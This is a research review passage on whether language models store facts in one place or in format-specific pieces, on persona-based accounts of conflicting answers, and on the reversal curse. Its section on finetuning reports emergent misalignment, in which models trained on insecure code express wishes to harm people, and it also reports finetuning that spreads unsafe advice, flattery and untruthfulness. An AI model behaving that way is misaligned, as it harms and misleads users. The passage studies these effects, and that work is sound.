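E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t)).

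Here E(f, t) is the first saved copy of the model that reliably answers questions about fact f in format t, and E(f, other) is the first that does so in any other format. E(t) is the first copy that reliably answers questions about at least a quarter of the facts in format t. For example, if a model becomes competent at multiple choice at training step 99,000 and first names Paris in another format at step 120,000, it should also pick Paris from a list by step 120,000.

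This prediction failed for 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable pairs of a fact and a format in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 50.3 percent of pairs in a 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives the smaller model's results by format.

| Format | Competent from step | Facts available on time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 70,000 | 31.9 |
| Fill in the blank | 70,000 | 47.4 |
| Open question | 85,000 | 49.7 |
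| Multiple choice | 99,000 | 72.3 |
| Negative multiple choice | 868,000 | 41.9 |
| Verification | last stage of pretraining | 65.3 |

Some of these failures follow from the definition of competence. Suppose 60 percent of the facts are already available in other formats when the model first reaches 25 percent in a new one. At most 25 of those 60 percentage points can be available in the new format by then, so at least 35 count as failures, however the model stores the facts. The prediction assumes that a format is a skill the model either has or lacks. If the model instead improves at a format gradually, a single store would also produce many failures.

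The figure for completion may instead be low because "The capital city of France is" can continue with "a" or "located" as naturally as with "Paris". This lowers the probability of the answer even if there is no gap in the model's knowledge.

Facts that the model could first handle in one of the two multiple-choice formats were available on time in other formats, excluding verification, only 3 to 42 percent of the time. For facts that it first produced in its own words, the range was 40 to 90 percent. Elhelo and colleagues point out that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. A faint trace of a fact in a single store might be enough to pick Paris out of four cities but not to name it unaided. Cases in which a model could produce an answer but not recognize it are therefore better evidence for separate pieces, but they were less common.

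A statistical test avoids the problem of thresholds. If a fact's ease of recall and a format's difficulty simply add up, then a fact that is easier than another in one format should be easier by the same amount in every format. Elhelo and colleagues fitted this additive model to the log-probability of the right answer and rejected it for every saved copy. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23 percent of the variance, up from 10 percent at the end of the main stage of pretraining.

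Most of the increase reflects a drop in the variance due to the format alone, which fell from 60 to 3 percent over the same period. The combinations accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variance both before and after. The increase therefore gives little support to the commenter who blamed later training, and finetuning on human ratings can't be the main source of this unevenness.

It is less clear whether the unevenness comes from storage. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so two facts that are both nearly certain in an easy format will have similar log-probabilities there, even if they differ in a hard format. This would violate additivity even if the model had a single store of knowledge.

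### Finding and removing the parts

Elhelo and colleagues then searched for the components on which each answer depends. They worked with four models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion, and used only facts that a model answered reliably in every format. For each fact and format, they gave every neuron and attention head an on-off switch and trained the switches to select a small set of components with three properties. In the case of the open question about France's capital, these are:

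- Necessary: turning the set off lowers the probability of "Paris" to the level of guessing.
- Sufficient: if the researchers replace "France" with meaningless characters such as "xx", copying in the set's activations from the original prompt restores "Paris".
- Specific: neither change affects France's capital in other formats, or other countries' capitals in open questions.

The search minimizes L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + βL_spar. The first three terms measure how far the model's probabilities are from those each property requires, and the last penalizes large sets. The researchers left out the completion format, added some two-step questions, and evaluated the sets on wordings the search had not used.

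They found sets with these properties in all four models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the set for a country's official language in one format lowered accuracy on that fact and format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying the set's activations into the corrupted prompt restored 69 to 100 percent of the lost accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter model gave similar results, except that the fill-in-the-blank set for official languages also restored 45 percent of the lost accuracy on open questions.

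To compare formats, the researchers averaged three quantities into an entanglement score, on which 0 means perfect separation. If removing a set cuts accuracy on its target by 80 percent, leaving 20 percent of it, and changes accuracy on other facts by 4 percent and in other formats by 6 percent, the score is (0.20 + 0.04 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.10. The average score was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for formats in which it chooses or judges one, so separation was partial in both groups and weaker in the second.

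Elhelo and colleagues argue that a shared store can't explain these results. If the model had one record of France's capital and a separate mechanism for reading it in each format, removing the record should harm recall of the capital in every format, and removing a reading mechanism should harm recall of every fact in its format. Removing the sets had neither effect. The researchers add that a mechanism that reads only one fact in only one format already contains information about which fact it serves, so calling it access rather than storage doesn't change their conclusion.

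It would matter to someone trying to correct the fact, however. If a route only leads from multiple-choice questions about France to a shared record, it need not contain "Paris", and changing the record would change the answer in every format. The sufficiency test doesn't rule out such a route, because the corrupted prompt lacks only the name of the country. The copied activations might supply "France", and the rest of the network might then look up the capital.

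### Would the search find separate parts anyway?

The search's success is harder to interpret because the search penalizes any component that other formats also need. It would therefore exclude a shared record even if the model had one, and could instead select whatever else contributes to a single format. Elhelo and colleagues reply that the sets also work on wordings and facts that the search never used. This is good evidence that the sets have real, specific effects, but it doesn't show that they hold most of what the model knows about a fact.

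The main searches also prevented the sets from overlapping, because a component chosen for one format was excluded from later searches for the same fact. When the researchers dropped this rule and searched again, the sets worked about as well and still had little in common. Their overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number in either set, averaged 0.05 for neurons, which means that two sets of 100 would share about ten. Random sets from the same layers had an overlap of 0.004, so there seems to be a small common core. But the penalty for affecting other formats was still in place, and that alone could have driven the sets apart.

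Running the search twice for the same fact in the same format would provide a useful baseline. If the two sets overlapped as little as sets for different formats do, the low overlap would not be evidence that format matters. Elhelo and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that they don't know how many sets of components could support a given fact. Earlier work by Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) gives some idea of what to expect. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, they developed the method that Elhelo and colleagues adapted, and ran it repeatedly on the same small groups of facts in GPT-2. With different random seeds, the sets of individual weights overlapped by only 3 to 4 percent. Removing three such sets together suppressed the facts about five times as strongly as removing one, so no single set contained all the weights that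 mattered.

When Bayazit and colleagues searched for whole neurons, the overlap was 34 to 44 percent. Elhelo and colleagues also selected neurons, so this is the closer comparison, and it suggests that an overlap of 0.05 between formats is not just an artifact of the search. However, the neuron sets in GPT-2 were less precise, and removing them also damaged unrelated knowledge.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found the kind of shared component that a search for specific parts would tend to reject. They looked for neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one person, place or organization across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron was the best candidate for Barack Obama under most variant spellings of his name. Reversing and amplifying that neuron's activation cut a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1 to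 0.12 and left its recall of facts about Donald Trump almost unchanged. A single neuron had a similarly selective effect for 131 of 200 well-known names. (Mor Geva is an author of both this paper and the one on formats.)

The researchers also replaced names with "X" in questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?" and activated the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63 percent of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 2 percent when they activated another name's neuron. One neuron therefore gives access to several facts about a person. However, it may do so by passing the person's identity on to separate records of the same fact for different formats. Yona and colleagues did not compare open questions with multiple choice or verification, and the effects were weaker in the other six models.

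If the pieces are separate, thinking might help because it lets a model use more of them. Elhelo and colleagues tested this by removing the sets they had found and comparing direct answers with answers after thinking. For landmarks and their countries in Gemma-2-9B, removing the set for the format in use lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent without thinking and by 12 to 30 percent with it. For each fact, they then removed the set for a different format, choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. This lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent without thinking and by 11 to 31 percent with it.

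A model that is thinking about a multiple-choice question may first write that the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt, and then find "Egypt" on the list. This plausibly depends on components for producing answers as well as those for choosing them. But the model also generates up to 200 tokens of thinking before it answers, and if the damage causes an error in any of them, that error can lead to a wrong answer. Some of the extra loss may come from these errors rather than from the use of other stored versions of the fact.

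### Why training might leave duplicates

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues propose that conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that a network uses in different contexts. A network might, for example, learn arithmetic once for calculus and again for physics, so that a better method learned for one would not carry over to the other. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Two networks produced the same picture of a skull, but the one evolved through an open-ended process had a much more orderly internal structure than the one trained to match the image. They hypothesize that language models split concepts in the same way.

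In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) made several copies of a 16,384-token vocabulary and encoded each stretch of a language model's training text in one of them. If "apple" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 16,884 in the second. The copies follow identical statistical patterns, so everything the model learns about English in one applies to the others, though nothing in the tokens themselves indicates this. The researchers therefore knew exactly what the model could share between the copies.

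The models mostly failed to take advantage of it. Howe and Wingate trained models with between about 1 million and 1 billion parameters on 131 billion tokens of web text, and found that performance worsened as the number of vocabularies grew. To reach one level of accuracy, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight vocabularies as with one. Models with more vocabularies also ended up less accurate, even after far more training than is usual for their size. In a model with 15 million parameters, two vocabularies raised the final loss by 0.154, which lowered the typical probability of the correct next token by about 14 percent (e^−0.154 ≈ 0.86). Four vocabularies raised the loss by 0.310, which lowered that probability by about 27 percent.

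The extra loss came from competition for capacity in the weights. When half the training data was random noise instead of a second copy of English, the model learned English as efficiently as if it had seen nothing else, but its progress on English stalled when that half was Russian. The model devoted capacity to any data with structure to learn, and when trained on two copies of English, it learned the same structure twice.

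The model could have shared its knowledge across vocabularies. In one experiment, Howe and Wingate started each token, such as "apple," with the same vector in every vocabulary and let the vectors change during training. The model then did as well as one with a single vocabulary. In another, they trained a model on one vocabulary, copied its token vectors to create up to seven more, and continued training for another 2 percent of the original steps. This model also did as well as the original. Continued training therefore preserves a shared solution, but ordinary training from a random start doesn't find one.

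As a possible remedy, Howe and Wingate tried to show the models that the vocabularies correspond by adding pairs in which the same text appeared first in one vocabulary and then in another. The models quickly learned to predict the second half of each pair almost perfectly, but in most cases they became no better at ordinary text. With two vocabularies, adding more pairs made a 1-billion-parameter model slightly worse. With eight, the pairs helped, but only once they made up half of the training data.

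The likely reason is that a model can take a shortcut in this kind of translation. It can copy the first half token by token, using a table that links each token to its counterpart, and still predict ordinary text separately in each vocabulary. Howe and Wingate don't know why the benefit appears only with many vocabularies. Perhaps a model has enough capacity to keep two parallel versions but not eight. Training that explicitly pushed the activations for matching texts together showed a similar pattern. With their standard settings, it removed more than 80 percent of the extra loss for six or eight vocabularies, about a quarter for four and none for two.

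How far this applies to real text is debatable. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) uses an equivalent construction and treats it as an upper limit on what models can transfer between real languages, because the copies match perfectly. Howe and Wingate call it a worst case, because the copies share no tokens. Both descriptions are fair. An open question and a multiple-choice question about France share the words "capital" and "France", so a model has far more help connecting them than it does with the separate vocabularies.

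Howe and Wingate therefore also used the separate vocabularies to judge how much a model shares between two kinds of text in ordinary training. They compared a model trained on one kind of text with two models trained on both kinds, one with a common vocabulary and one with separate vocabularies. If the model with the common vocabulary does no better than the one with separate vocabularies, it is probably sharing little. For English and Chinese, common-vocabulary models with 87 to 620 million parameters performed much more like the models with separate vocabularies than like those trained only on English, but the training was too short to show whether this would last.

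Their other case study addresses formats more directly. They invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them in short biographies and in question-answer pairs. A model with 35 million parameters trained only on the biographies could complete 83.8 percent of the facts in a biography. When a model of the same size was trained on both formats, with a separate vocabulary for each, the figure was 51.5 percent. With a shared vocabulary, as in ordinary training, it was 18.8 percent, even though the model answered nearly all the direct questions correctly.

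That model had almost every fact in its weights but could not use most of them to complete a biography. Calderon and colleagues would call this a failure of recall, and Howe and Wingate list their results among the failures that compartmentalization might explain. But if the model had used one record of each fact for both formats, adding the questions should not have reduced its ability to complete biographies so much. The researchers chose the number of people so that the model would run short of space, and a larger model would have less of a conflict. It would also have room to keep both versions of every fact, and perhaps even less pressure to merge them.

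## The view that beliefs belong to the character the model is playing

The persona view explains conflicting answers by which character the model is playing, whereas the uneven-access and separate-pieces views explain them by how the model stores and retrieves facts. A model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, and it becomes good at predicting what each of them would write. If it gives conflicting answers in two conversations, it may be playing two characters who believe different things.

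### Why prediction rewards a guess about the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, considers a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To predict the next words, a model needs to estimate what else a person who believes this would believe. An average of everything people have written about rutabagas won't provide that estimate, because hardly anyone believes they are sentient.

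Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even the statements that contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. Articles by A-type authors are consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not, so a network that can infer the author's type from the opening statements will predict the rest better.

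A small network trained on 10,000 of these articles learned to do this. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article. Of the articles the network generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author and 36 percent only with an O-type author. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, 89 percent of its output was A-type. The question of which statements this network believes has no good answer unless one first specifies an author.

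Bayes' rule describes how such a guess should change as the text goes on. For two kinds of author, one writing in the 1880s and one writing today,

odds after the text = odds before × p(text | 1880s) / p(text | today).

Suppose one text in 100 comes from the 1880s, and each of the sentences below is ten times as likely in such a text as in one from today. (These numbers are invented.) The text then gives the number of states in the United States. An author in the 1880s would write 38, and an author today would write 50.

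| Latest sentence | Odds, 1880s to today | Probability of "38" |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| I called at the telegraph office. | 10 : 99 | 9% |
| The gas lamps were already lit. | 100 : 99 | 50% |
| My carriage was late again. | 1,000 : 99 | 91% |

None of the sentences mentions the states, and the model's weights stay the same throughout. The weights must therefore encode both numbers from the start, and the text determines which one the model produces. A novelist writing today might use the same three sentences, but the narrator would still say 38, and the model has to predict the narrator's answer. The calculation also treats the sentences as independent clues. In real text, gas lamps and carriages tend to appear together, so the second adds less than a factor of ten.

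Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that Llama-3.1-8B behaves much like this. They showed it up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as, for example, a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and then asked whether it would say a new statement. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards the persona, which their formula, a version of Bayes' rule, treats as a change in the starting odds. They fitted the formula without some strengths of this push, and its predictions for those strengths correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

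However, the formula works for any hidden feature of a text. Bigelow and colleagues also applied it to a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news. So a good fit is evidence that the model weighs clues about what kind of text it is continuing, but it doesn't show that the model represents the kind of text as a person.

### Simulators, role-play and the assistant

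*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, supplied much of the view's vocabulary. It calls a model trained to predict text a simulator, and the characters in its output simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims, though nobody attributes those aims to the laws. Similarly, a network can produce a character with firm beliefs and then, if the scene changes, produce that character's opponent equally well.

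In a paper from the same year, Andreas makes the testable claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these representations then influence the text the models generate, as the author's type did in the encyclopedia.

The central idea of *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) is that a chatbot plays a part, but unlike an actor, it has not studied the part in advance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it in 20 questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never chose one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise keeps open a range of characters that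 fit the conversation so far, and that each new sentence narrows the range.

Shanahan and colleagues apply this view to factual errors. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022 may name France, the winner in 2018, as the current champion. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018 and doesn't literally believe that France is the champion. They also suggest generating an answer several times to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely. If its weights contain wrong information, it will keep repeating the same error. A deceptive character may also be consistent within one conversation, but it will tell different things to listeners who know different things.

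Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before finetuning, and were unsure how well the picture would apply afterwards. Marks and colleagues extend it to finished assistants. In their account, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and each finetuning example makes personas that would give the example's answer more probable and the others less so. Finetuning therefore narrows the distribution as the sentences about gas lamps do, but it changes the weights, so its effect carries over to every later conversation. The result is still a distribution, which the context narrows further. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the assistant is the same coherent character in every conversation, or that its character explains everything it does.

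### Do only characters have beliefs?

The persona view has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, only the characters a model plays have beliefs. Andreas writes in a footnote that if a model has learned from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. Shanahan and colleagues likewise hold that the simulator has no beliefs of its own. On the strong form, a character may believe that Paris is the capital of France, but the model itself has no belief about it.

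In the weak form of this view, the model has knowledge that all its characters share, and the character it is playing determines how it uses that knowledge. A novelist who knows that the French government is in Paris can still write a geography teacher who places it in Lyon. Marks and colleagues often compare the model to an author in this way, and they attribute some of the assistant's errors to things the author doesn't know.

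This dispute is partly about the word "belief". Shanahan and colleagues accept that a character can say something false in good faith because the weights contain incorrect information, so they too think characters draw on information in the weights. The substantive disagreement is over whether anything inside the model marks one answer as true regardless of which character is speaking.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, came close to testing this with a small network trained on arithmetic attributed to invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning (addition, for example) and a false one (subtraction, for example). Some agents mostly used the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. The researchers then had the network predict agents' answers for operators those agents had never used in training, and fitted probes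 to its activations just before the answer.

The probes could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever agent was speaking. For the least truthful agent, they recovered the true answer in 93 percent of cases and the false one in 96 percent. For the most truthful agent, the figures were 100 and 79 percent. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation were correct in only 24 to 48 percent of cases. The network therefore seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the agent.

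This gives some support to the weak form, because every agent draws on the same two calculations. But a defender of the strong form could reply that the network has no answer of its own, only one for each kind of agent. The experiment also made truth and falsehood equally easy to compute, which may not be the case in real text. Evidence from larger models leans towards the weak form. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting a model to play historical figures changed its statements but barely changed its internal representation of truth.

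### Finetuning that changes the speaker

If a model has learned which kinds of speaker tend to be right, a hint about the speaker should affect its answers even on subjects unrelated to the hint. The TruthfulQA benchmark is well suited to testing this because the most common internet answers to its questions are wrong. Andreas describes an experiment in which a model's answers were truthful about 38 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts included facts that would help with the test questions.

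Joshi and colleagues produced a larger effect by finetuning Alpaca, an open assistant from 2023. They trained it on truthful answers to 80 percent of the benchmark's questions and tested it on 164 others. A training answer might be that blood type has no influence on personality, while a test question asked about weather and climate. An automatic judge rated 74 percent of the finetuned model's answers truthful, up from 39 percent before finetuning. Training on false answers to the same questions lowered the figure to 10 percent. Finetuning on one ordinary question-and-answer dataset left it at 38 percent, and finetuning on another reduced it to 24 percent, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. A quarter of the truthful training examples worked as well as all of them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that finetuning switched the model to a truthful persona and taught it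 few new facts.

Some of this could be explained more simply by the model learning to answer "no", which would raise its score because many of the questions rest on a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. When they used 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error. Training on falsehoods still cut it to 31 percent. So the evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions is firmer than the evidence that truthfulness does.

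The arithmetic network provides better evidence that personas are responsible, because Joshi and colleagues could remove the personas from its training data. When some agents were truthful with every operator and others with none, the network predicted that a truthful agent would also be truthful with a new operator. When each agent was truthful with a different selection of operators, the network no longer predicted this, and it even gave false answers for the most truthful of the agents it was tested on.

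Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as though it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. Bird names contain no information about the number of states, so the model must already have had the old figure, and finetuning made it more likely to use it. Neither poor retrieval nor duplicate storage would lead anyone to expect this error. However, the model might have inferred only that the text was old, without representing anyone who lived at the time.

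In related work, models trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the users in the training examples had explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was essentially the same. On the persona view, the request matters because it suggests that the character writing the code is obedient rather than malicious.

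Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how close prompts were to the harmful training data, and found that the finetuned model behaved worse on closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data in another format while keeping the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. When they instead prompted a model to play an evil character, its behaviour did not depend on distance. They conclude that finetuning does not simply replace the assistant with an evil character.

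Marks and colleagues' version of the view can accommodate this, because a prompt unlike the training data may bring back the usual assistant. But that reply would fit almost any pattern unless a measurement made beforehand predicts how far a persona will spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They finetuned 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts (instructions given before the conversation), to show one of four behaviours, such as flattery or constantly mentioning goblins. The further a prompt's activations were from the default assistant's before finetuning, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues infer that a shared default persona influences all of the more local personas.

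Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one topic, and measured how often they did so on others. For each pair of topics, the two rates, suitably rescaled, followed roughly the same line in all five models. But the spread of unsafe advice also depended on which layers the researchers trained. Training only the last three layers could teach a model to give unsafe medical advice with less effect on other topics than training only the first three. Both methods used the same examples, which provided the same evidence about the speaker, so an inference about character can't be the only thing that determines how far a behaviour spreads. These experiments measured conduct, so it is uncertain how much of this carries over to facts.

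### Conflicts without a change of speaker

The persona view is weakest at explaining inconsistent answers from the same character. If an assistant can say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, both answers come from one character. People also recall some facts more easily in one direction, so a human character could fail the second question too. But nothing about the character explains why models no longer do worse on reverse questions when they can choose from a list of answers, or why repeating "Let me think." helps them recall facts.

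A defender might suggest that the reverse question leads the model to play a less knowledgeable speaker. If so, the model should answer correctly when told to answer as an expert on British rock. Without evidence that it does, the suggestion only redescribes the failure.

Marks and colleagues discuss similar cases. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded in its thinking that it does, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. People don't often change their minds like this about simple sums. Marks and colleagues suspect the model was combining incompatible ideas of the assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because such questions look like tricks.

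They attribute other odd mistakes, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to the limits of the underlying model. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, but either way the author is still writing a character. This is a fair defence of the persona view, but it doesn't explain the mistake. If the model failed because it couldn't reach a fact, or because it had stored two versions, the explanation has to come from one of the other views. The weak form of the persona view is therefore compatible with either of them, since the knowledge that characters share could be one store or many pieces.

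### What the three views predict

The views make different predictions about when answers should conflict. Their supporters have not stated all of these predictions, so some entries in the table are what seems to follow most directly from each view. The entries for the persona view assume that it is not combined with either of the other two.

| Case | One store, uneven access | Separate pieces | Personas |
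|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed questions | The model may fail in one direction, but thinking or a list of options often helps. Correcting the stored fact changes both directions. | The model can know one direction and lack the other, or have a different answer for each. Correcting one need not change the other. | Reversal makes no difference if the speaker is the same. |
| Rephrasing | Some wordings bring out the fact, while others produce a guess or no answer. | Different wordings or formats can produce different answers, each of them stable. | The answer changes only if the new wording suggests a different kind of speaker. |
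| Conflicting prompts | The prompt competes with one stored answer, and wins more often when that answer is hard to recall. | The prompt may win in one format and lose in another. | The outcome depends on whether the character would trust the prompt. |
| Fiction | The real fact stays in the store and is available again once the story ends. | Fictional and real facts may sit in different pieces, and ambiguous wording can bring out the wrong one. | Answers follow what the narrator or character would believe. |
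| Role-play | A character's false statements leave the model's internal record of the truth intact. | What the model internally treats as true may vary with the topic and format, even for one character. | Strong form: what the model internally treats as true changes with the character. Weak form: only its statements change. |

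## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

Reversed questions are a convenient first test of the three views, because researchers can teach a model an invented fact in one order and then ask for it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with made-up celebrities. They used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions and paired them at random, so no model could have been trained on the facts before. In 30 of the facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts hold in both directions. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order.

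The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on these documents and tested it with new prompts. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50 percent is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.)

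A model that scores zero might still have learned a faint association. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference for any of four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each. A larger training set didn't help, and neither did switching to Llama-7B. The effect also appears outside biographies. Llama-1 models answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly after learning instructions of the form "Answer this question with X", but less than 7 percent when the instructions put the answer first ("Answer with X when you see this question").

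GPT-3 could infer the reverse of a statement, but only when the statement was in the prompt. Given a statement in one order and three solved examples, even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, completed the reverse at least 97 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) treats this limit as one case of a wider pattern. Citing Lampinen and colleagues' (2025) comparison of finetuning with learning from the prompt, it says that models generalize flexibly from information in their context but often can't use what is in their weights as flexibly.

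### Real parents and valid inversions

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 well-known people. It named 79 percent of the parents, which gave 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, and it produced the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33 percent. GPT-4 had already named every parent in these pairs, so the 33 percent should be compared with 100 percent rather than 79.

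This is weaker evidence than the results for invented celebrities, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. The gap probably exists because many texts start with Tom Cruise and mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, while few start with her. GPT-4's finetuning might also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals, but the Llama-1 models showed a similar gap without that finetuning. Frontier models of early 2026 did much better on reverse questions, though still mostly worse than on direct ones, and most of GPT-5's gap disappeared with thinking enabled.

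The slogan "A is B, so B is A" is convenient but describes the reversal curse poorly. A fair test has to use the inverse of the relation, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. "Alice's child is Bob" implies that Bob's parent is Alice, but not that Bob's child is Alice. A model that drew the second conclusion would have swapped the two names without understanding the sentence.

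A model that learns to reverse facts might just be linking the two names and producing either one when it sees the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for this with nonsense words. They took models that had learned to reverse facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and gave them "glon are more dangerous than". The models never completed it with "femp", and they connected the two words only when the resulting statement was true.

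### Why forward training leaves the reverse blank

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows where the failure comes from by analysing a transformer with one layer. This very small network reads an entity and a relation and scores every possible answer. Everything it learns is in one matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each answer. To answer a question, the network adds the entity's column to the relation's column. (It actually averages them, but halving all the scores doesn't change which one is highest.) Ma and colleagues treat a reverse relation as the negative of the forward one, so for a reverse question the network subtracts the relation's column. This idealizes the finding that relations between words often correspond to directions in a model's activations.

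Suppose the training data consists of two facts, that the capital of France is Paris and that the capital of Japan is Tokyo. Many matrices would fit these facts. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and is small when the matrix contains few independent patterns. For two facts, Ma and colleagues' solution, multiplied by 12 to clear the fractions, is as follows.

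| Answer | France | Japan | Paris | Tokyo | "capital" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Japan | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Paris | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tokyo | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To find the capital of France, the network adds the "France" and "capital" columns. Paris gets 7 + 2 = 9 and every other answer gets −3, so the network answers correctly. To find the country whose capital is Paris, it subtracts the "capital" column from the "Paris" column, which is all zeros. France and Japan both get 2, while Paris and Tokyo get −2. The network has learned that the answer is a country, but not which one. Berglund and colleagues found the same in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

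Jeon and colleagues give an even simpler version with two words and no relation. When a network is trained to predict "Paris" from "France", its prediction depends only on the weights in the "France" column, so training changes only those weights. If all the weights start at zero, the probability of "Paris" after "France" approaches 1, while the probability of "France" after "Paris" stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary, however long training lasts.

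Ma and colleagues found a way to fill the empty block without stating any reverse facts. It depends on four numbers, measured before the multiplication by 12:

- l is how strongly the "France" column favours Paris over Tokyo.
- g is how strongly the "Paris" column favours France over Japan.
- f is how strongly the "France" column favours France over Japan.
- m is how strongly the "Paris" column favours Paris over Tokyo.

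By symmetry, the "Japan" and "Tokyo" columns do the same for the other pair. These numbers contribute

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

to the nuclear norm. With only the forward facts, l = 1 and f = m = 0, so the contribution is 1 + |g|. It is smallest when g = 0, and any knowledge of the reverse would make the matrix more expensive.

Ma and colleagues' identity bridge adds trivial training examples, such as "France is France" and "Paris is Paris". These force f and m up to at least 1. If f, l and m are all exactly 1 and g is between 0 and 1, the contribution becomes √(4 + (1 − g)²), which now falls from about 2.24 when the reverse block is empty (g = 0) to 2 when g = 1. The rest of the norm can shift the best value of g, but Ma and colleagues prove that the best value stays above zero, so the network answers the reverse question correctly.

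At g = 1 all four numbers are equal, and a single pattern in the matrix distinguishes the French pair from the Japanese pair in both directions. This nearly matches the one-store view. The same architecture can therefore form a one-way record or a shared one, depending on the rest of its training data.

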